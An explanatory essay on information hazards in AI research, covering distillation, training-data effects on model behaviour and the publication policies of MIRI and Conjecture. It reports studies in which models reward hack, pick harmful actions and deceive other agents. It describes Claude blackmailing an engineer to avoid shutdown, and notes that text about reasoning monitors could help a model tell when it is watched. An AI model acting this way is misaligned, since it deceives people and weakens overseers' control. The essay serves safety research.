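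Companies object when others distill their models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check them or tell how much the copying contributed to the resulting models. But the reported number of exchanges is large enough to matter, since it is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek needed for its smaller models.

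The outputs could count as either a template or data. Each one is a specific string of text that a developer can store and count, which makes it data. But no single answer is dangerous in the way a pathogen's sequence is, and none contains instructions for reasoning well. The student learns the skill by imitating many examples, much as Bostrom's impressionable person picks up a personality from a role model.

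Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the sequences contained nothing about animals. The effect generally didn't appear when they trained a different base model on the numbers, so the numbers didn't contain a preference for owls that any reader could extract.

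A model's outputs are probably best described as data that is used as a template. A developer can deal with a data hazard by deleting the dangerous passage, but a student model can learn from answers that contain no such passage. The developer can instead show less of the template. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. That makes imitation harder but doesn't prevent it, because people still see the final answers, which the company can't hide without withdrawing the product.

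### When the learner is an AI system

Developers train language models on public text, including papers and stories about AI. If training on descriptions of badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave worse, those descriptions can be hazardous even if no human reader would misuse them. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether such training has this effect.

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they used a language model to write two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. One set claimed that Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and the other claimed that it never does. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of tests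 before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second.

The result has several limits. One of the five models Hu and colleagues tested didn't hack more after training on the first set. They also put all of the up to 150 million tokens at the end of training, which probably made the claims unusually influential. Standard *post-training*, in which developers later teach a model to be a helpful assistant, removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as deceiving users. But some less visible influence may have remained. When models were later put in an environment that rewarded hacking, those trained on the first set reasoned about maximising reward more often than the others.

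In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the whole training process instead of its last step. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and changed only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more with added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the bad one. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

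| Text about AI in training | Bad action, situations covered | Bad action, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which made no difference in situations they didn't cover. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% don't indicate a strong overall preference. The web text may already have contained so many bad examples that adding more had little effect. Filtering helped, but it removed about 9% of the web documents, including much neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement can't all be due to removing stories about villainous AI.

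Even after identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad documents did slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training corrects behaviour more easily when a model represents it clearly. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a crude measure of what an agent would do.

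### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has applied this idea to its own products. In one test, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model took the situation for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AI systems behave, most likely from science fiction. After they trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AI systems that behave well, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

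*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a post by a critic, objects to how the company presented this research. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. Anthropic had said it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, but the critic thinks the research is only vaguely related to that claim.

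The objection seems largely right. Good stories may reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Kutasov and colleagues do have some further evidence. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it had learned to associate AI systems in general with bad behavior. Removing the bad stories and retraining the model would be a more direct test. Tice and colleagues came closest to this with their filtered model, but it was far smaller than Claude, and their filter removed much more than bad stories.

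Kutasov and colleagues also found that a template alone wasn't very effective. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do something unethical, in situations much like those in the tests. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. A model may therefore generalise more from an explained principle than from behaviour it can copy. If the same is true of bad behaviour, which they didn't test, an essay that argues persuasively for deception might do more harm than a transcript of an AI deceiving someone.

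### Text about people, and how much text it takes

The text doesn't have to be about misbehaving AI. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on documents about people who use AI assistants. The documents described the same tasks but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on documents in which most users wanted to exploit others attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models.

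Kumar and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and the remaining fish double each month up to a limit. With five copies of the original model, the fish always lasted the full 12 months. Replacing one copy with an agent trained on the exploitative documents made the stock collapse early in all 15 runs. In a separate comparison, one agent trained on the documents about badly behaved AI from Tice and colleagues caused a collapse in 10 of 15 runs. That agent hardly ever planned to deceive the others, whereas the agent trained on the exploitative documents often did, so the two kinds of text seem to damage cooperation in different ways.

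These findings matter because AI companies regularly publish reports on how people misuse their products, and later models may train on them. But the synthetic documents all had the same slant, whereas real reports make up a tiny part of varied training data. Kumar and colleagues partly addressed this by diluting the documents with web text. When the synthetic documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the model still endorsed the claim that users are mostly exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The effects on behaviour were less regular.

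A single author probably has little influence of this kind. Hu and colleagues saw most of the change within about 59 million tokens, roughly 22,000 posts of 2,000 words each. *consider keeping your threat models private*, an early 2025 post on the EA Forum, cites this limited influence as one reason for calm and adds that developers can train against threats they know about. Its author still recommends private discussion of dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially horrific. The argument from volume is weaker for a topic with almost no other coverage, since a model may learn about it from only a few documents, but none of these experiments tested such a case.

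### Where this belongs in Bostrom's scheme

A text that makes a model behave badly is an information system hazard when classified by effect, even though Bostrom usually leaves AI out of this category. As with his exception, a computer virus that infects an AI, the trouble starts with an input. But here the model then does the damage through its own choices, so the case also partly resembles his artificial intelligence hazard.

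Classified by mode, a story about a scheming AI is closest to a template hazard, because the fictional AI is a bad role model. A document that only describes scheming is closer to an idea hazard. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for writing training documents, which forbid demonstrations in documents meant only to describe a behaviour.

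Most of the texts in these experiments aren't strictly information hazards, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information. The stories were fiction, and the claim that Claude always hacks its rewards was false. But the effect presumably doesn't depend on whether a text is true. Accurate reports of misuse, or of a real model that cheated, could have the same effect, and they would fall under the definition.

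True technical information could also affect a model simply by being useful to it. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model trained on these might be able to infer when it is being monitored. They think it may be worth filtering such material out of the training data, which would still leave it available to people.

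## What the classification implies for publishing or withholding a design

Like filtering training data, each of the other ways of dealing with hazardous information works against some kinds of hazard but not others.

### Which response suits which hazard

A warning is usually enough for an infohazard, because the person at risk is the reader. If she knows roughly what kind of harm to expect, she can decide for herself whether to read on. The main exceptions are people looking for information that would harm them, such as someone in a crisis searching for a suicide method.

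A reader's consent doesn't justify sharing an exfohazard, because the harm falls on other people who haven't agreed to it. A warning doesn't protect those people, and it may attract readers who would cause the harm. Only limiting access helps, either by telling just a few people who have a good use for the information or by waiting to release it until it can do less damage.

Bostrom's transfer modes are more useful for deciding what to change in a paper. Redaction can deal with a data hazard if the missing data would be hard to recreate. It seldom works for an idea hazard, because the rest of the paper usually reveals the idea. An author would have to delete the explanation of the idea, the experiments that test it and the graphs that compare it with alternatives, which may leave little to publish.

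An author can reduce an attention hazard by publishing quietly, with a dull title, no press release and no ranking of the most promising approaches. But people who could use the work for safety may miss it too. Quiet publication also doesn't stop a reader who is already looking for the information, so it would be a poor way to handle a pathogen's genetic sequence.

These measures can interfere with each other. If a paper mentions that its authors have removed "the three settings that made the agent work", readers don't get the data, but they learn that only three settings matter.

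### One researcher and three results

Suppose a researcher, Nora, has an ideal theory of agents that learn, a heuristic that makes the theory practical, and a safety result, a way to check what such an agent has learned before it acts. The check works only on agents that use both the theory and the heuristic. Nora can publish everything, publish only the theory, share everything with ten colleagues, delay, or say nothing. If she delays, she will release the safety result as soon as the heuristic appears somewhere else. If she shares everything with her colleagues, they will do the same.

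The invented figures below give the chance that somebody builds an agent of this kind without adequate protection within five years. They rest on these assumptions:

- Somebody builds the agent once the heuristic gets out, whether it comes from Nora or from people who found it independently.
- Developers who have a sound safety result from the start leave the agent unprotected 30% of the time. For those who get it late the figure is 50%, and for those who never get it 90%.
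- Nora's result has an even chance of containing a mistake that makes it useless. Her ten colleagues would find and fix the mistake, and so would the readers of a full publication.
- Each colleague has a 1% chance of letting the heuristic out.
- Publishing the theory alone doubles the yearly chance that others find the heuristic.

For example, if others have a 10% chance of finding the heuristic each year, the probability that they find it within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If Nora delays, the probability that her unchecked result leaves the agent unprotected is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, so the risk is 0.41 × 0.7 = 0.29.

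| What Nora does | Others' yearly chance is 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Publishes only the theory | 17% | 61% | 83% |
| Shares within the group | 9% | 23% | 35% |
| Delays | 7% | 29% | 47% |
| Says nothing | 9% | 37% | 61% |

If others are unlikely to find the heuristic, Nora should delay. If they will probably find it soon, she should publish everything, because she can't stop the agent from being built but can at least make sure developers have the check. If the likelihood is somewhere in between, the group is her best option.

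Publishing only the theory is a poor compromise here. It gives others a clue to the heuristic but no protection, because the safety result is useless without the heuristic. If the theory gave no clue, its figures would be the same as those for silence, and Nora would also get some outside criticism of the theory. So before she publishes it, she needs to estimate how much it would help a competent reader guess what is missing. She might also try to state the safety result as a theorem about any agent with certain properties, but the list of properties may describe the heuristic well enough for somebody to reconstruct it.

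The figures for the group depend heavily on how far Nora can trust her colleagues. If each colleague had a 5% chance of leaking the heuristic, the 9% in the first column would rise to 23%, and Nora would do better to tell nobody. Delay depends instead on Nora noticing when somebody else finds the heuristic, and a company might use it for years without publishing anything.

The model also leaves out any good the agent might do, and it makes no distinction between a disaster next month and one five years from now. If extra years would give people time to develop better safeguards, full publication is worse than it appears in the table.

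*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* suggests a simpler comparison between *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and *capabilities* (making them more powerful). It uses three ratios: the number of researchers who would use the work for alignment to the number who would use it for capabilities, the progress each alignment use would bring to the progress each capabilities use would bring, and the good done by a unit of alignment progress to the harm done by a unit of capabilities progress. Suppose 50 people would use Nora's heuristic for alignment and 500 for capabilities, but each of the 50 would make twice as much progress with it. The first two ratios multiply to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so publication is worthwhile only if a unit of alignment progress does more than five times as much good as a unit of capabilities progress does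 harm.

The post concedes that hard numbers are practically impossible to get. It suggests that if a good outcome depends on one of these nearly unknowable factors, the work may not be safe to share openly. This reasoning seems one-sided, because the case for withholding depends on the same factors. If the third ratio is ten, for example, keeping the heuristic secret does harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

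Nora may not be the only person who has the heuristic. Suppose five people have found it, publishing it would be harmful, and each of them has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Suppose five people independently decide whether to publish a design that should be withheld. Even if each of them is right nine times out of ten, the design will be published about two times out of five, because it takes only one person to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if nobody is reckless and everyone cares only about the common good, since the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing.

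In one model, each person estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is above zero. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50%.

One remedy is for each person to be more cautious. Before publishing, Nora can ask what her heuristic is probably worth assuming she is the most optimistic of the people who have it, because her decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is best if good and bad actions are equally common and everybody follows the same rule. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1. When the true value is −1, the four-person rule cuts the chance of a wrong publication from about 50% to 9%.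 When the true value is +1, the chance that somebody publishes falls only a little, from almost 100% to 94%.

The people involved can also vote. If a majority of the five has to approve, a harmful design gets through only when at least three people make the same mistake, which happens just under 1% of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would stop even more harmful designs, but it would also block more beneficial ones. If each person has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial design harmful, somebody blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

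These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If the five people have read the same papers and share the same blind spot, they may all be wrong at the same time in 10% of cases, and then neither a vote nor a larger group makes any difference.

It's also unclear who should vote. People who thought the heuristic was dangerous may have stopped looking for it, so a vote among those who found it favours the optimists. Others who would suffer from its misuse have no vote. If people need the details to decide, Nora can't consult them without spreading the exfohazard. For cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that she imagine a vote among everyone in her position and publish only if she thinks a majority would agree.

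The main objection to the principle comes from the paper that proposes it, which admits it isn't clear that the principle would have done good in the past, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle because of this admission.

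Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be far too deferential, so a tendency towards unilateral action may have brought them closer to the right level of deference. That defence is weaker now that scientists win prizes for being first. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the narrower point that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Agents who know they are in this situation and allow for it, as in the calculation above, largely escape it. The 41% applies to people who trust their own judgement and haven't thought about how many others are making the same decision.

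### MIRI's nondisclosure by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has probably gone further than any other research group in withholding theory. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

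MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as what it means for a system to reason about the real world, and couldn't tell in advance what the answers might lead to. It said they might resemble interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds to guarantee a limit on the error. Insights like this make calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing them widely would be safe. Or the answers might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. Because it may take years to see which kind an insight is, MIRI argued for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

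It added that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because new theory won't have time to influence how people build it. Most of the theory's effect will then come from direct use in making current systems safer. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close powerful AI was, and they didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was very close.

Another reason was that some researchers at MIRI had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. People who look only for ideas that are certainly fit to share ignore many that are probably harmless, and the best ideas may be among them. This is an argument for delaying the decision about publication, and it would apply even if MIRI eventually published everything. The evidence is the researchers' own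 reports.

MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little. It compared its notes to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the ideas into a few equations. It still expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit people and raise money, get less criticism from outside, and do less to help other researchers. It also acknowledged that the longer it waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on its results and the more likely they would be to duplicate them.

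In a 2020 strategy update, MIRI's director Nate Soares wrote that the main non-public project had "largely failed". MIRI reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and has since described its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" (MIRI, 2024). Replying to a forum post by Roko, a MIRI staff member explained that the organization has moved mainly into communications and policy and does much less alignment research than before.

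The evidence doesn't show that secrecy is why MIRI got stuck. The problems were very hard, and most public attempts to solve them have also failed. Outside critics might have spotted a dead end sooner, or they might have gotten stuck too. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. MIRI received major support in 2020 and 2021, spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and at the end of 2024 hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019. Outsiders also can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because they haven't seen what MIRI withheld.

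In its earlier, published work, MIRI helped develop reflective oracles, which Meulemans and colleagues used in 2025 in a theory of agents that predict one another. The idea had been public for about ten years by then, and the resulting theory still couldn't be run directly. This fits MIRI's view that such work is of little immediate use to engineers, though one example can't show how the unpublished ideas would have fared.

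One advantage of withholding nearly everything under a blanket rule, rather than deciding case by case, is that readers can infer very little from an organisation's silence on a topic.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a London company founded to do alignment research, published its internal "infohazard" policy in 2022. The policy covers only information that would speed up the development of powerful AI, which is an exfohazard in the terms used here.

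Conjecture's staff label every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private information can go to looser groups, such as everybody at another organisation. Anyone may hear public information, though Conjecture still distinguishes between a forum post and a press release, roughly the difference between publishing quietly and drawing attention.

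The labels apply to whole projects where possible, because single ideas are too hard to track. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the "infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, must give reasons if he refuses. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. This protects well against an over-optimistic individual, but it gives every member a veto, which risks blocking good work, as described above.

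Conjecture's main argument for limiting access is a calculation of how likely secrets are to stay inside the company. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that they all do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% only 4%. With five employees at 95% each, it would be 77%. The calculation treats all leaks alike, though Conjecture says some are much worse than others. But it shows why a small company might keep secrets from its own staff.

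Conjecture also takes attention hazards seriously. Its examples of sensitive information include the fact that it is using, or is just interested in, an already published technique for training networks faster. Staff shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if somebody asks directly, they should say that they follow a policy of hiding some things and explain why. This is a reasonable compromise between being honest and not drawing attention to the secret.

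Much of the policy guards against ordinary human weakness, such as boasting to romantic interests or sharing online documents whose editing history still contains deleted secrets. Someone who meets an outsider with an idea close to a secret project is allowed to listen to the idea but not discuss it, even if the two might never meet again. Conjecture wants access to secrets to carry no status. This may be difficult, since Slepian and colleagues found that keeping an employer's secrets made people feel more important.

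It also predicts that secrecy will be a strain, especially for staff who work only on secret projects or whose friends are outside the group, and it identifies stress as a cause of leaks. One remedy it discusses is telling a trusted friend about a project in general terms, but not how it works. Warning the friend and getting their consent first is appropriate here, because keeping the secret may be a burden even if the information itself does them no harm.

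### Leake's case for not publishing

Tamsin Leake, who founded the alignment organisation Orthogonal, has followed a similar approach on a smaller scale. In *Orthogonal*, she describes Conjecture's policy as a sensible precedent and unlisted posts, which people can normally find only with the link, as a reasonable default for publishing. She also reports unlisting some of her existing posts because people were being careless about exfohazards.

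In another post she goes further and asks people to stop publishing ideas or research about AI on open forums. She judges a piece of work by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities, and thinks it almost never does. Her reasons are that far more people work on capabilities, with more money, and that a safe design is only a few changes away from an unsafe one. She rejects the excuse that an idea is already public, because ideas can always become better known, and she objects to even a small increase.

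Critics in the comments made several good points. One argued that capable people can't do their best thinking under "paranoid secrecy". Another thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to help capabilities. Researchers have more ideas than they can test and ignore most of them, so the valuable information is which ideas work. This fits the search example in the previous section, and it implies that Nora's heuristic becomes much more hazardous once she has shown that it works. A vague, untested suggestion would probably do little harm.

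A third critic pointed out that secrecy can preserve mistakes about danger. People who don't know what the leading companies are doing tend to overestimate how new their own ideas are. If they are then too frightened to test the ideas or show them to anyone, they never learn of their mistake and may be burdened by a secret that was never worth keeping.

Leake's advice also has a practical problem, which she acknowledges. Researchers have nowhere to share such work safely, and she suggests that they keep it to themselves. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* identifies only informal networks that pass documents around, and says it would be hard to expand them safely.

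### What companies keep back

The largest AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, mostly without calling them hazards. OpenAI, for example, has not disclosed how it trained o1. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

This also affects safety research. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suggests that the companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models. He thinks this may be why a recent Anthropic post on shaping Claude's motivations contained so little detail. His guess is plausible, though he is making it from outside the companies. Such a company would be in Nora's position, with a safety result that makes sense only to people who know the secret method.

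A company, however, gains commercially by keeping the method secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is preventing harm, protecting its profits, or both. Sharing safety results with outside evaluators, or with competitors under an agreement, would preserve some of the benefit. A company that refuses even that needs a better explanation than the danger to the public.

### What secrecy costs

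In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy in military technology can give a country a short-term advantage but weakens it in the long run. People who work in secret escape the criticism that would expose their errors, and sometimes their corruption.

In the table above, this drawback appears as the 50% chance that Nora's unchecked safety result is wrong. The botulinum toxin case is a real example, since other laboratories couldn't discover that an existing antitoxin worked until they obtained the organism. A wrong safety result can be worse than none, because developers may rely on it and drop other precautions.

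Secrecy can also remove a subject from public control. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed secrecy allowed a small security elite to decide nuclear policy. In the late 1970s they worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published what they had found. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build one, but thought undermining the secrecy was worth that risk. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right.

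People who favour openness in AI often point to computer security, where researchers regularly publish software flaws so that others can fix them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) and concluded that publishing often favours defence in computer security, but that one can't assume the same for AI. Much depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether there is a defence that is easy to put in place. A company can patch software on millions of computers overnight, but there is no equally quick fix for people's tendency to believe a convincing fake.

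By these criteria, Nora's safety result is a fairly good candidate for publication if few teams are likely to build such an agent and all of them would read her paper. It's a poor one if hundreds of teams could build it and the check is expensive, because a single team that skips it is enough to cause harm.

### How long a secret lasts

The value of secrecy also depends on who would eventually break it. Conjecture designed its policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other measures. Its written lists of who knows each secret might even help a spy choose whom to approach. LessWrong, where much of this research appears, offers even less protection. When a user suggested a feature to restrict who could read a post, someone apparently replying for the site said that it couldn't keep out even a "determined individual".

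If a government's intelligence service is the main danger, a small research group probably can't do much except avoid writing things down. But a government has to know that the information exists and care enough to steal it, and a commenter in the same discussion doubted that any government cared about such posts. Even if one government steals the information, secrecy may still be worthwhile when most of the risk comes from the number of careless people who might build something, because it helps keep that number small.

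Evidence about competitors is easier to find. Withholding GPT-2 delayed a public full-size version by about six months, and R1 came out about four months after o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

This figure is weak evidence about how long a particular secret lasts. It compares the overall performance of models, which a competitor might match in three months without learning the secret, by using a different method, more computing power or distillation. The figure also comes from the part of the field where the most people are working on the same problems.

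Agent theory has moved more slowly. Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000, and the first practical approximation appeared in 2009, even though the theory was public the whole time. If discoveries arrive at random, an average wait of nine years means about a 10% chance of discovery each year, and an average wait of four months means a 95% chance. At 95%, Nora should publish everything, since others will almost certainly have her heuristic within a year. At 10%, she would do better to share it with the group if she trusts them. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth for an obscure theory, but it comes from a single case. Far fewer people worked on AI in that period, and none of them had AI agents to help.
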